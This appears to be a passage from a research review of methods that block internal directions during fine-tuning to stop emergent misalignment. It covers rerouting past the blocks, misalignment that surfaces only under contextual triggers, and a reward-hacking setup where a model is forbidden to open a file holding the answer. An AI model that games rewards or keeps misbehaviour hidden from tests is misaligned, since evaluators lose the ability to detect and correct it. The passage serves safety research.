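|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| 1.0 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

At t = 0.1, the unwanted contribution was less than half as large in the blocked run as in the unblocked run, but the blocked model had also learned only about half as much. Throughout the run, 80% of what it had learned was unwanted. A trainer who compared the two runs after the same number of steps would miss this problem, which a comparison at the same training loss would have revealed from the start.

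Blocking the second feature as well would leave only the intended one, so the model would learn the right thing, but slowly. The output would reach 0.9 at t = 2.3, compared with t = 0.16 without any block. A trainer who sees slow progress will be tempted to train for longer, which also gives any unwanted feature that the block missed more time to grow.

### The return of misalignment in BLOCK-EM

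BLOCK-EM provides the most detailed evidence of something similar in a language model. Its main results came from one epoch of training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu then continued training on bad financial advice for more epochs, with the same penalty on the same 20 latents at layer 20. Misalignment gradually rose on held-out evaluation prompts, even when the penalty was strong.

They closely examined one checkpoint, trained for two epochs with λ = 3,000. Two epochs are only about 185 updates at their usual batch size of 64. The checkpoint gave about 32% misaligned answers, not far below the 40% after one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison is rough because the learning rate stayed at half the usual starting value in the longer runs but fell to zero in the one-epoch runs.

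Slower learning probably doesn't explain much of the protection that BLOCK-EM gave in the first epoch. As the penalty grew stronger, the final fine-tuning loss rose only modestly, and the model still gave bad financial advice about as reliably. In the toy model, by contrast, the blocked run lags far behind at t = 0.1.

The penalty stayed near zero throughout the longer runs, so training probably did not gradually overcome the block and push the 20 latents back up. However, the penalty covers only the tokens of the training completions, which here are all financial advice. The same latents could have risen on questions about other subjects without affecting the penalty. Since emergent misalignment concerns behaviour on other subjects, it would be worth measuring the latents' strengths on the evaluation prompts too.

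Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations, which could all be true at once:

- **Feature drift.** Fine-tuning changes the model's representations until the 20 latents no longer stand for what they stood for at the start, so the penalty restrains the wrong things.
- **Incomplete coverage.** Other directions at layer 20 can also carry the misalignment, and the layers up to that point learn to use them.
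- **Downstream bypass.** The penalty's gradient doesn't reach layers 21 to 32, so these layers learn to produce misaligned answers from a representation that still satisfies the penalty.

### Testing for a downstream bypass

The simplest test is to stop the later layers from learning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the longer runs with layers 21 to 32 frozen, and misalignment still returned, so changes in the first 20 layers are enough to bring it back. The later layers may still contribute when they are free to change, so the result shows only that a bypass is not necessary.

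A block at the last layer suppressed misalignment much less than one at layer 20. Since no later layer can bypass a block at the last layer, this suggests that bypassing is not the main weakness of the layer 20 block. However, the poorly matched dictionary at the last layer may partly explain the weaker suppression.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used activation patching, which replaces some of one model's activations with another's without changing the weights. They ran the original model and the two-epoch checkpoint on the same text. As the checkpoint generated each new token, they replaced that token's activation at layer 20 with the original model's, and layers 21 to 32 ran on the result. Misaligned answers fell from about 32% to zero. None of the answers were incoherent, and the model refused 2% of the prompts.

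In this checkpoint, the later layers could not produce the misalignment without some signal from layer 20. Together with the freezing experiment, this is strong evidence that the signal forms in the first 20 layers. But the patch replaces the whole activation, including harmless changes from fine-tuning, so it doesn't show which directions carry the signal. It therefore can't distinguish feature drift from incomplete coverage.

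A different patching experiment is harder to interpret. Ustaomeroglu and Qu patched each layer separately, replacing the activations of the prompt's tokens and then letting the checkpoint write its answer without further changes. Patches at earlier layers reduced misalignment more than patches at layer 20 or later. They treat this as weak but consistent evidence that the early layers matter.

Part of that pattern could follow from how transformers work. When the model writes its answer, each layer uses information computed from the prompt at that layer. Replacing the prompt's activations at layer 5 changes this information in the 27 layers above, while replacing them at layer 25 changes it in only seven. An early patch could therefore have a larger effect even if fine-tuning had altered all the layers equally. But the altered layers above an early patch can reintroduce some of what it removed,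 so the size of this bias is unclear.

### Drift or incomplete coverage

The evidence against feature drift is less convincing. Ustaomeroglu and Qu cite earlier findings that dictionary features usually keep their function when a base model is instruction-tuned. They also found that the SAE reconstructed layer 20's activations about equally well throughout the longer run.

Good reconstruction shows that the dictionary can still describe the activations, but not that each latent has kept its role. Suppose one latent accompanies harmful advice and another accompanies harmless advice. If fine-tuning swapped their roles, the dictionary would reconstruct the activations as well as before, yet a penalty on the first latent would now restrain harmless advice. Reconstruction quality is also averaged over everything the activations contain, and the part that carries misalignment may be small. Repeating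 the original steering tests on the two-epoch checkpoint would be more informative, because they would show whether the 20 latents still control misalignment there.

To test for incomplete coverage, Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for directions the model might have moved to. They repeated their selection procedure, this time comparing the original model with the two-epoch checkpoint, and kept the 20 best latents. These averaged 14 percentage points on the same score for inducing and repairing misalignment, compared with 24 for the first set, or about 0.6 of its steering capacity.

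This comparison slightly understates the new latents' strength. A latent can remove only as much misalignment as the model has, and the two-epoch checkpoint probably had less than the model used for the first set. The scores for the first set also come from the original selection, so they don't measure how much control those latents kept after the blocked training.

The new latents show that layer 20 still had unblocked directions capable of controlling misalignment, but it is less clear that training had rerouted through them. In the toy model, the second feature contributes 0.29 even when nothing is blocked, and its rise to 0.80 indicates rerouting. A comparable test here would be to fine-tune for two epochs without a penalty and measure the new latents in the resulting model. If they were equally active in that model, the block had missed part of the original mechanism. Coverage would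 also be incomplete if they were more active under the block, but that result would mean that blocking some directions increases learning through others.

Finally, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the longer runs with a larger block containing latents from both the first comparison and the two-epoch checkpoint. Misalignment was lower than with the original block at every epoch and penalty strength they compared. This suggests that the new latents played some part in the return of misalignment.

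However, the combined set had 100 latents and the original had 20. In the one-epoch runs, larger sets also generally suppressed misalignment more, and the model the latents came from made little difference when the sets were the same size. Adding latents also makes the total penalty stronger at the same λ. The improvement could come from the larger number of latents, whether or not the added ones were those that training had started using instead. A fairer control would take all 100 latents from the first comparison and train for just as long, with λ adjusted to give a similar total penalty.

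Ustaomeroglu and Qu's conclusion that incomplete coverage best fits the evidence seems reasonable. There is good evidence that the first 20 layers bring misalignment back, and the new latents make it plausible that they do so through other directions at layer 20. It remains possible that some of the original latents changed their function. Under either explanation, a list of latents that worked for one epoch may not be adequate for two.

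Misalignment did not return in a similar way with Nadaf's projection. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers on any of the 83 groups of evaluation prompts. But its score for giving the bad advice in the training data also fell to zero, so it may never have learned the narrow task in a way that would still work once the projection was gone. Rerouting matters most when a model keeps fitting the data despite the block, as it did in BLOCK-EM. A run in which the narrow task disappears is a poor test of whether the model would have learned the unwanted behaviour by another route.

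### Blocking activations and blocking gradients

A trainer could stop the weights from updating along a direction instead of removing that direction from the activations, which would let the model compute normally. In the toy model, this does no more to prevent rerouting, because removing the first feature from the input and freezing w₁ at zero both keep the feature's contribution at zero.

Gradient blocking and ablation can have very different effects in a network with many layers. Suppose a matrix in a late layer already converts an input x into a component of 0.5x along the unwanted direction v. Gradient blocking can keep the factor 0.5 fixed, but training can still change an earlier layer so that x rises from 0 to 2. The component along v then rises from 0 to 1, even though no weight has been updated along v. At the layers where the trainer applies ablation, it would remove this component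 regardless of its source.

Nadaf found that ablating the persona subspace prevented misalignment, but projecting it out of the weight gradient barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it. The model still learned most of the narrow task, with an adherence of 0.819 instead of 0.902.

The comparison is imperfect because Nadaf's gradient runs trained only the two matrices through which each layer writes to the residual stream, while the activation runs trained seven types of matrix. But each result has its own control, and the two results differ greatly. Grant and colleagues' gradient experiment with their "evil" vector supports the same conclusion.

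In another run, Nadaf did the reverse and kept only the part of the gradient inside the subspace. This produced 11.5% misaligned answers and a narrow-task adherence of 0.507. Updates inside the subspace were therefore enough to produce some of the misalignment, but updates outside it could produce practically all of it. That is what one would expect if training could change the weights in several interchangeable ways, so that blocking one made no difference to the outcome.

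The projection may also have failed because it protected the wrong weights. The subspace describes how the model's activations differ between text by reckless speakers and text by cautious ones, and the weight changes that produce misalignment may have a different structure. Nadaf reports that the subspace, when applied directly to the writing matrices, overlaps with the misalignment direction in the weights about as much as expected by chance. The changes fine-tuning actually made were about a hundred times more concentrated in another set of weight directions, which Nadaf calls the write core.

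Nadaf built the write core's eight directions from the weight changes in published models that were already misaligned, whereas the activation subspace came from the original model and a set of descriptions. A trainer who moves the block from activations to weights may therefore first need misaligned checkpoints, which the activation method did not use.

Preventing fine-tuning from writing into this core had some effect. Nadaf measured it with a margin, the average log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned answers to the same prompts. The constraint lowered this margin by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for the same constraint on a random subspace. The statistical support is borderline (p = 0.052 with related prompts treated as a group), and the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

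The constraint also damaged the model's ability to portray a competent bad character when asked. The margin for this fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while the random constraint left it almost unchanged at 9.56. This loss is less complete than the loss of the narrow task under activation ablation, but the constraint also protects less against misalignment. The available weight-based methods have either kept most of the narrow task and failed to prevent misalignment, or reduced misalignment slightly while considerably damaging the model.

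Editing the weights after training was no more successful. Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of a misaligned model's writing matrices, then extracted the subspace again from the edited model. About 97% of the new subspace lay in the space the edit was meant to clear. Steering the edited model towards misalignment also took effect at the same strength as before. Removing the subspace from those weights evidently did not stop the model from representing it in its activations.

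These results favour acting on the activations, as concept ablation fine-tuning does. They don't show that activation blocks prevent rerouting, since BLOCK-EM's penalty also measures activations. That penalty is a weaker block than ablation, though, because it leaves the latents' existing contribution in place. No comparable experiment has run ablation for several epochs while the model kept learning the narrow task.

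### Ablating a direction and steering away from it

Even among methods that act on activations, a small change in the operation can reverse the effect. Drake and Eberstadt tried both ablating their misalignment direction, which they call the misalignment persona, and steering away from it.

Some evidence suggests that this direction contributes to misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt added it to a related model that had not gone through the same fine-tuning, 2.83% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they added a random direction. In a 32-billion-parameter model already misaligned by bad medical advice, ablating that model's own direction in a group of late layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Ablating it in every layer reduced them to 3.1% but made more answers incoherent. The direction therefore accounts for much of the behaviour, though the rest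 may have other sources.

They then ablated the direction throughout fine-tuning on insecure code, using LoRA on Qwen2.5-32B, and removed the ablation before testing. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 1.6% of the time (about 13 of 800 answers), compared with 4.4% (about 35 of 800) when they ablated a random direction and 4.75% without any ablation. The model also kept most of the narrow skill, writing insecure code 8.0% of the time compared with 10.4% for the random control. These figures come from one training run per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

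Steering away from the persona direction during training had the opposite result. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. Without steering, 24.0% of its answers were misaligned. Subtracting the direction at a strength of 2 raised this to 37.8%, and a strength of 4 raised it to 51.2%. Adding a random vector of the same length lowered misalignment to 15.5%.

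The result held across three training seeds, with increases of 23 to 27 percentage points. The random controls ranged from 15.5% to 19.4%. The increase therefore depends on the direction and is not a general effect of disturbing the model during training.

According to Drake and Eberstadt, this happens because training strengthens the direction to compensate for what the steering subtracts, and the extra strength remains afterwards.

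Ablation need not do the same. In the earlier steering example, the bad examples are easiest to fit when the component along the direction is 3, and the model starts at 2. If the trainer subtracts 2 during training, the model has to raise its own contribution to 5 to reach a total of 3, and its contribution is still 5 after training. Ablation sets the component to 0 whatever the weights are. Raising the model's own contribution can't improve the fit, so there is no gradient in that direction and the contribution stays at about 2.

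Steering away can strengthen the direction that the trainer wanted to weaken. Ablation removes the pressure to strengthen that direction at the layers where it is ablated, but it makes the examples harder to fit, so training may use other directions or restore the component at a later layer. A test that measures only the original direction might detect the compensation caused by steering but miss rerouting around an ablation.

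Drake and Eberstadt instead argue that removing the direction helps with data such as insecure code, where the harm is covert, but can backfire with openly harmful data such as bad medical advice. Their experiments cannot establish this, because the two tests differed in model size, training method and the operation as well as in the data. They did not ablate the direction while training on medical advice.

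Other results suggest that the operation matters more. Nadaf ablated a persona subspace during fine-tuning on bad advice and found no misaligned answers, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu reduced misalignment with a latent penalty on six subjects, mostly forms of bad advice. Neither method backfired on openly harmful data. These studies used other models and blocked several directions instead of one, so running ablation and steering on the same model and data is still most likely to settle the question.

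### When the remaining route is the intended one

Moving learning to another route can be useful. In the toy model, blocking both unwanted features leaves the intended one as the only way to fit the data. All training-time blocks depend on a similar shift, because the trainer wants the model to learn the narrow task without affecting its behaviour elsewhere.

Drake and Eberstadt think this explains why their ablation worked on insecure code. In their account, a model with little capacity to change uses the existing misalignment persona as a shortcut, because a malicious character is already somewhat disposed to write insecure code. A model with more capacity can build a separate mechanism for the coding task. Blocking the persona removes the shortcut, so training builds the separate mechanism instead.

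The rank of the LoRA matrices limits how complex a change training can make to the weights. In Qwen2.5-32B, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Updating every weight reduced the rate almost to zero. The rate of insecure code was higher at rank 64 than at rank 1, although it did not rise steadily. Each rank had only one training run. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models showed no similar decline in misalignment, which stayed at or below about 2%.

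From the beginning, full fine-tuning also seems to have taught the model the coding task separately from broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt tested eight checkpoints from one run. At most 0.75% of answers were misaligned at any checkpoint, while the rate of insecure code rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% at step 67. There was no early period of broad misalignment that later training removed.

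Drake and Eberstadt added a penalty on the distance between the new weights and the original ones, at three strengths, and found that it did not push learning back towards the persona. At the two higher strengths the model stopped writing insecure code, while misaligned answers remained at 1.1% or less. A constraint can therefore stop learning instead of redirecting it. A low misalignment rate after blocking is a good result only if the model has also learned what the trainer wanted.

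Bad medical advice is a harder case, because full fine-tuning on it produced broad misalignment in about 22% of answers. Drake and Eberstadt broke the resulting weight change into components, added only the largest ones to the original model, and then gradually added more. Misalignment rose steadily and approached the full rate only after they had added many components. Many parts of the weight change therefore contributed, which makes it less likely that blocking a few directions in the weights would have been enough. This result doesn't show how many activation directions carry the behaviour, since many weight changes can contribute to the same one.

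To estimate before training which directions it would use, Drake and Eberstadt measured the slope of the training loss as they moved the activations along the persona direction. A negative slope means that moving towards the persona makes the training examples easier to predict. In the original model, the slope on insecure code was −0.52 along the persona direction and about zero along a random direction. But the slope along the persona direction was also −0.37 on secure code, so much of the apparent benefit did not depend on the code being insecure.

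Drake and Eberstadt also measured the slope at the end of full fine-tuning on four data sets. Its size was 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for advice on extreme sports, 0.130 for risky financial advice and 0.150 for bad medical advice. Misalignment increased in the same order, at 0.1%, 6.4%, 13.9% and 21.7%. They acknowledge that four data sets with one run each are too few to establish a reliable predictor.

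The slope of the loss could also mislead a trainer who used it to check a block. In the toy model, the slope along each feature is proportional to the remaining error, so it approaches zero once the model fits the data. After the blocked run, the slope along the first feature would be close to zero even though the second feature was supplying 80% of the output. A flat loss along a blocked direction means that restoring it would barely improve the fit, but the trainer has to test the model's behaviour to find out what has replaced it.

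## Suppressed behaviour that returns in other contexts

A model may give few misaligned answers on a test because it never learned the unwanted behaviour, because it learned the behaviour but shows it only in contexts the test leaves out, or because training replaced it with a different fault that the test doesn't count. A trainer who blocks directions wants the first outcome, but the average score on a fixed set of prompts can be the same for all three.

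### Reading a low misalignment rate

Suppose a model gives misaligned answers to 40% of questions that resemble its training data and to no others. If 5% of users' questions are like this, 2% of all its answers will be misaligned. A test with only questions unlike the training data would still measure a rate of 0%.

To check whether the behaviour is only suppressed or was never learned, a trainer can ask the same questions again with cues from the training data added. A control model fine-tuned on good examples should get the same prompts, because the cues alone might cause odd answers. To check whether the block has replaced one fault with another, the trainer also needs to test other behaviours and compare the results with those of the original model and a model fine-tuned without the block.

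| Outcome | General questions | Same questions with training cues | Tests of other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Low misalignment | Low misalignment | No change |
| Learned but not expressed | Low misalignment | High misalignment | No change |
| Exchanged for another fault | Low misalignment | Low misalignment | Worse |

The outcomes can also occur together. Nadaf's steering experiment on the original model shows a clear exchange of misaligned answers for incoherent ones. Raising the dose from 0.30 to 0.50 cut the misalignment rate from 45.4% to 5.4%, but only because most answers became incoherent and so no longer counted as misaligned. Of the answers that stayed coherent, 87% were misaligned.

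### Removing the subspace after training

Projecting the persona subspace out of an already misaligned model while it wrote its answers cut misalignment by 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%), much less than doing so during fine-tuning. Nadaf suggests that the trained model had other ways to express the behaviour. One further run gives this some support, because the projection left no misaligned answers among 2,800 in a model made misaligned through a single steering direction.

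Nadaf also tried three permanent weight edits, all to the writing matrices. He measured their effects with the same log-probability margin he used for the write core and did not generate any text, so it is unknown how the edited models would answer.

The first edit tried to separate a misaligned disposition from the ability to portray a bad character, which a novelist might want from a model. Nadaf extracted a direction for each from the original model, then removed from its weights the part of the misalignment direction that did not overlap with the portrayal direction. That part was nearly all of the misalignment direction, so the two directions are geometrically distinct. Yet the edit lowered the margin for misaligned answers by 0.23 and the margin for portraying bad characters by 0.46, whereas a selective edit would have lowered the misalignment margin more. The difference between the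 two drops is within the noise, and the test had little power to detect a small selective effect.

In three published misaligned models, the second edit deleted the part of the weight changes that lay in the persona subspace. Fine-tuning had raised the models' margins by about 30, and the deletion lowered them by at most 0.15. This is unsurprising because the deleted part was only about 0.3% of the total change.

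### The re-injection test

For the third edit, Nadaf projected the subspace out of six matrices, two at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. He then tested how easily the behaviour came back by adding the persona direction to the activations at increasing doses. If the edit had removed the behaviour, the model should need a larger dose or respond less steeply as the dose increased, whereas the usual dose should still work if the edit had only suppressed it.

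The test defines the onset as the smallest dose that raises the margin by 4 above the model's own starting level. Both the edited and the unedited model reached it at 0.15, with doses tested in steps of 0.075. The edited model's margin then rose about 21% more steeply with the dose than the unedited model's. A random direction never raised the margin that much.

Injecting the old direction would prove little if the behaviour had moved to a new one, so Nadaf extracted the persona directions again from the edited model. About 97% of their squared length lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

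However, both results follow fairly directly from the design. The edit changes what six matrices write to the residual stream, but the injection adds the direction after that point. Most later layers are unedited and read the direction as before, so the onset should stay about the same. The other 45 layers can also still write along the persona directions, so a second extraction can find them. Nadaf acknowledges this limit and does not claim that the edited weights reverted.

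The model in this test was also the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had no misaligned training. The test therefore shows that the edit left intact a capacity the model already had. It doesn't show that a learned disposition survived, and the second edit is better evidence of that.

A model's response to an injected vector also doesn't show that the model has learned to misbehave. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering vectors taken from models fine-tuned on insecure code can make a target model broadly misaligned without changing its weights. The steered models had higher misalignment rates than the fine-tuned models. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect.

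A trainer could still use the test by comparing how large a push produces misaligned answers in the protected model and in the original. Suppose these answers begin when the component along the persona direction reaches 3, and the component normally sits at 0 in the original model. The original then needs a push of 3. A model that has partly learned the behaviour and sits at 2 needs a push of only 1, and a model whose later layers have stopped responding to the direction needs more than 3. If the block succeeded, the protected model should need the same push as the original. But the two will also match on ordinary prompts if the component rises only when the prompt contains a certain cue, so the trainer would have to repeat the test with the cue present.

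The failure of all three edits is weaker evidence against editing weights than it seems, because they share one basis. Each takes directions found in the activations and projects them out of the writing matrices' outputs. These weight directions overlap with the misalignment direction only at chance level, which probably explains all three failures. Nadaf did not edit the write core after training or compute which weight changes most affect the persona component of the activations. An edit in either of those bases might work better.

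Nadaf ran the edited model again without any injection, using a prompt that presented bad behaviour as what was expected. The margin rose above the onset threshold according to the paper's main text, but stayed below it according to the appendix.

### Misalignment behind contextual triggers

The evidence on triggers is much better for methods that change the data or the prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful data with various protections, then asked them Betley and colleagues' eight questions, both unchanged and with cues from the training data added.

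In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the question about a person bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. In another experiment, the training set mixed insecure code with harmless chat, and the cue for misaligned answers was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table gives average rates over the eight questions, except in the recipe row, which covers only the fishing-trip question.

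| Protection | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% safe recipes in the data | GPT-4o | Fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| 80% harmless chat in the data | GPT-4o | Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 80% harmless chat in the data | GPT-4.1 | Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 harmless examples afterwards | GPT-4o | Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
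| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Teaching materials | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Mixing has this effect because training on harmless chat examples penalises misbehaving everywhere, but not misbehaving only around code. When the code cue was present, the models still misbehaved broadly, giving harmful advice and endorsing extreme views on subjects unrelated to code.

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. The rate after 10,000 harmless examples is based on roughly ten answers in 2,400, all from two of the eight questions. The teaching result did not appear clearly in GPT-4o, which gave 0.3% misaligned answers with the cue. The mixing results are the most convincing, because they held across three or more training seeds and also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1.

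Inoculation prompting produced the least predictable triggers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a system prompt telling the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Models trained without this prompt gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers. Most models trained with it never or almost never did so when it was absent at test time. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also raised the rate, though by less and very unevenly. With a second inoculation prompt, only wordings very close to the original brought the persona back.

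Some changes to the training data reduced the misalignment even with the trigger present. Training GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers instead of another model's lowered misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts no longer triggered any. DeepSeek-V3.1 also improved, but Qwen3-32B did not. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that included their reasoning lowered its rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Most of this drop may not come from the reasoning text, because training on the same answers with the reasoning deleted lowered the rate to 6.3%.

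These were small supervised runs, but Dubiński and colleagues cite a similar result from a production setting. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied safety training to models that had learned to reward hack. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

Dubiński and colleagues did not test preventative steering, KL regularisation, ablation or latent penalties, so their study gives no direct evidence about blocking directions. Preventative steering is the most obvious concern because, like an inoculation prompt, the steering vector supplies the unwanted trait during training and is absent afterwards. A prompt that pushes the activations in the same direction might therefore trigger the trait. One could check this by testing the trained model on prompts that naturally push activations in that direction, such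 as requests to play a villain.

Some evidence suggests that Nadaf's ablation during training keeps the suppressed behaviour from returning in other contexts. The ablated model gave no bad advice even on the subject of its training data, which is the first place to look for a trigger, but that check covered only 236 answers to ten groups of prompts. It is less clear whether a latent penalty like BLOCK-EM's does the same, since the model keeps giving bad financial advice by design. Asking the general questions in a financial setting would show how far the bad behaviour extends around that subject.

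### Changes in refusal from preventative steering

Tang and colleagues tested whether preventative steering replaces one fault with another. Chen and Arditi had recommended the method because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but they had not measured whether the models still refused harmful requests. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that induce sycophancy or hallucination, adding the matching persona vector at 13 strengths from 0 to 3. They then tested refusal with HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which measure how often or how fully a model complies with harmful requests, and with unsafe prompts from XSTest.

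The table gives the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, without steering and at the greatest strength.

| Model | Sycophancy, no steering | Sycophancy, strength 3 | Hallucination, no steering | Hallucination, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.2% | 11.9% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20% | 14% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48% | 48% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

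The hallucination vector also affected refusals, though nobody had intended it to. Most of this effect came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96% in every model. The usual checks did not reveal it, since coherence stayed level or rose slightly and MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of runs.

The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied by benchmark. In Llama, compliance rose on HarmBench but fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on XSTest. In the larger Qwen model, the HarmBench score did not change, the StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, and the XSTest score rose by 17 points. The smaller changes may be noise, but the hallucination result is less likely to be, because the HarmBench score fell by 39 to 85 points in all three models.

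This large effect is less clearly an improvement on the original models. The unsteered rates in the table are far higher for the hallucination data than for the sycophancy data, which supports the earlier suspicion that steering partly restored refusals that the training had weakened. Tang and colleagues did not run the refusal benchmarks on the original models, so we can't tell whether steering restored the earlier level or went beyond it. They also used only XSTest's unsafe prompts and left out its harmless requests that sound dangerous, so this audit could not detect whether a model had begun refusing those.

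### What an evaluator must know in advance

Choosing tests therefore raises the same problem as choosing directions. A fault outside the test set goes uncounted. Even with a better block, someone has to think of the fault, the context that brings it out, or both before the test set can include it.

The context is often the easier part to guess, because the trainer has the fine-tuning data. The trainer can take cues from the data's subjects, formats and system prompts and add them to existing questions without predicting what the model might do wrong. This would have found the Python-string trigger. It would be much less likely to find a trigger such as the opposite of an inoculation prompt, and it works poorly when the harmful examples are a small, unnoticed part of a large data set. Dubiński and colleagues suggest expanding the standard tests as far as possible, although they doubt that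 this reliably catches unknown triggers. They also point to SURF, a tool that uses the structure of the training data to search for unintended behaviour.

A trainer can check for side effects with benchmarks written for other purposes. These need no hypothesis about the particular block, but each covers only the faults its designers had in mind, so it helps to use several. For example, sycophancy steering made Llama look slightly safer on XSTest but less safe on HarmBench.

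Tuning a block on its test score makes the problem worse. Trying many strengths or sets of directions and keeping the one with the lowest misalignment rate favours settings that prevent the behaviour, but also settings that suppress it only on the test prompts or replace it with something the judge doesn't score. Testing on new questions of the same kind would correct for chance differences between prompts, but would not reveal behaviour in untested contexts or faults the judge doesn't score. To detect those, the trainer needs to hold back some contexts and kinds of behaviour for testing after the settings are chosen.

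## Whether directions found for one unwanted behaviour cover others

If different unwanted behaviours depend on the same internal directions, a trainer could use a known fault to find those directions and guard against faults nobody has foreseen. This is the main hope for handling unforeseen faults, and holding back some kinds of behaviour for testing would also test it. Earlier results give it some support, since models made misaligned by different data move in similar directions. Training on one fault can also bring out others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a finding by Taylor and colleagues that models trained on low-stakes reward hacks went on to new hacks and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour.

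### What the faults would have to share

Suppose a trainer has found a direction for fault A and blocks it while fine-tuning on data that would otherwise produce fault B. The block helps only if training would have produced B through that direction and has no other way to produce B that is nearly as easy. The model must also be able to learn the new narrow task without the direction.

Blocking the direction for one unwanted behaviour can leave most of the direction for another unblocked, even when the two are far more similar than chance. If their cosine is 0.4, blocking the first covers only 16% of the squared length of the second. Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014.

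A direct test would find directions using one unwanted behaviour, A, and fix which of them to block and how strongly. It would then fine-tune the model with that block on data that produce another unwanted behaviour, B, and measure B. The test would need two comparisons, one blocking unrelated directions that the model uses as heavily and one blocking directions found using B itself. If blocking A's directions reduces B no more than blocking the unrelated ones, while blocking B's own directions works, then the directions found for A do not cover B. If blocking B's own directions also fails, the experiment cannot show whether A and B share directions.

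How much such a test shows depends on how different B is from A. B may be the same fault in training data on a new topic, as when directions found on financial advice are applied to health data. It may be the same fault committed through a new exploit, such as reading a hidden answer instead of rewriting a test. Or it may be a new kind of fault, such as sycophancy when the trainer has only studied broad misalignment. Only transfer to a new kind of fault would protect against one that nobody has thought of.

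### From bad financial advice to other topics

The best evidence on new topics comes from BLOCK-EM. Ustaomeroglu and Qu took the 20 latents they had found using bad financial advice and penalised them while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six other data sets. Five contained bad advice, on health, careers, law, education and cars, and the sixth taught the model to introduce vulnerabilities into code.

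With λ at 13,000, misaligned answers were 93% less common than after ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over the six data sets and two seeds. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and adherence to the narrow task fell by 4.14% in relative terms (for example, from 80% to about 77%). Freezing the layers above the block gave similar transfer.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tested transfer in the reverse direction, in case financial advice was an unusually good source of latents. They ran the whole selection procedure on a model fine-tuned on bad health advice, then penalised the resulting latents during training on financial advice, and this also suppressed misalignment. They repeated the original transfer test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using financial advice to find new latents in each model, and again saw large reductions in misalignment across all six topics combined.

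These results are strong evidence that the latents are not specific to finance. A trainer who found them on one data set could reasonably expect some protection on another that causes the same problem, at least in a short training run.

But Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured the same outcome after each fine-tune, using the same 29 prompts, judges and rubric. They had also chosen the latents for how well they controlled misalignment on 44 similar prompts. The experiment therefore varied the cause of the misalignment but did not test whether the latents would control a new, unforeseen behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu leave other undesirable behaviours to future work.

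The 29 prompts cover a fairly broad range of faults, including false statements of fact, deception about the model's identity, power-seeking and illegal recommendations. If the penalty reduced each of these, that would be modest evidence that the faults share directions. A single pooled rate doesn't show whether it did, and 29 prompts are too few to split much further by type of fault.

The sycophancy direction is a second example of a direction that works whatever the training data look like. Fel and colleagues studied a training stage in which OLMo 3, an open model, learns to prefer one of two answers. This stage makes the model more likely to give up an answer when the user objects, although a language-model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the examples. Removing 30,000 pairs that activated a sycophancy direction barely helped. Penalising the model for letting its preferences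 depend on that direction kept sycophancy near its earlier level and preserved most of what the stage improves. The trainers could not find the source of the sycophancy in the data, but they had identified it as the problem and could measure it.

### Penalising a hack direction during reinforcement learning

A test on reward hacking can measure a different outcome, which is how often a model exploits a flaw in the reward. Fel and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B on a version of Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target. A second file contains the exact target, and the instructions forbid the model to open it. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second, whether or not the model opened the file.

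They score each attempt by the highest component that any of its tokens has along a hack direction at layer 19. They then express the score as s, the number of standard deviations above the average for 32 attempts at the same problem, and subtract it from the reward r:

r′ = r − 0.4s

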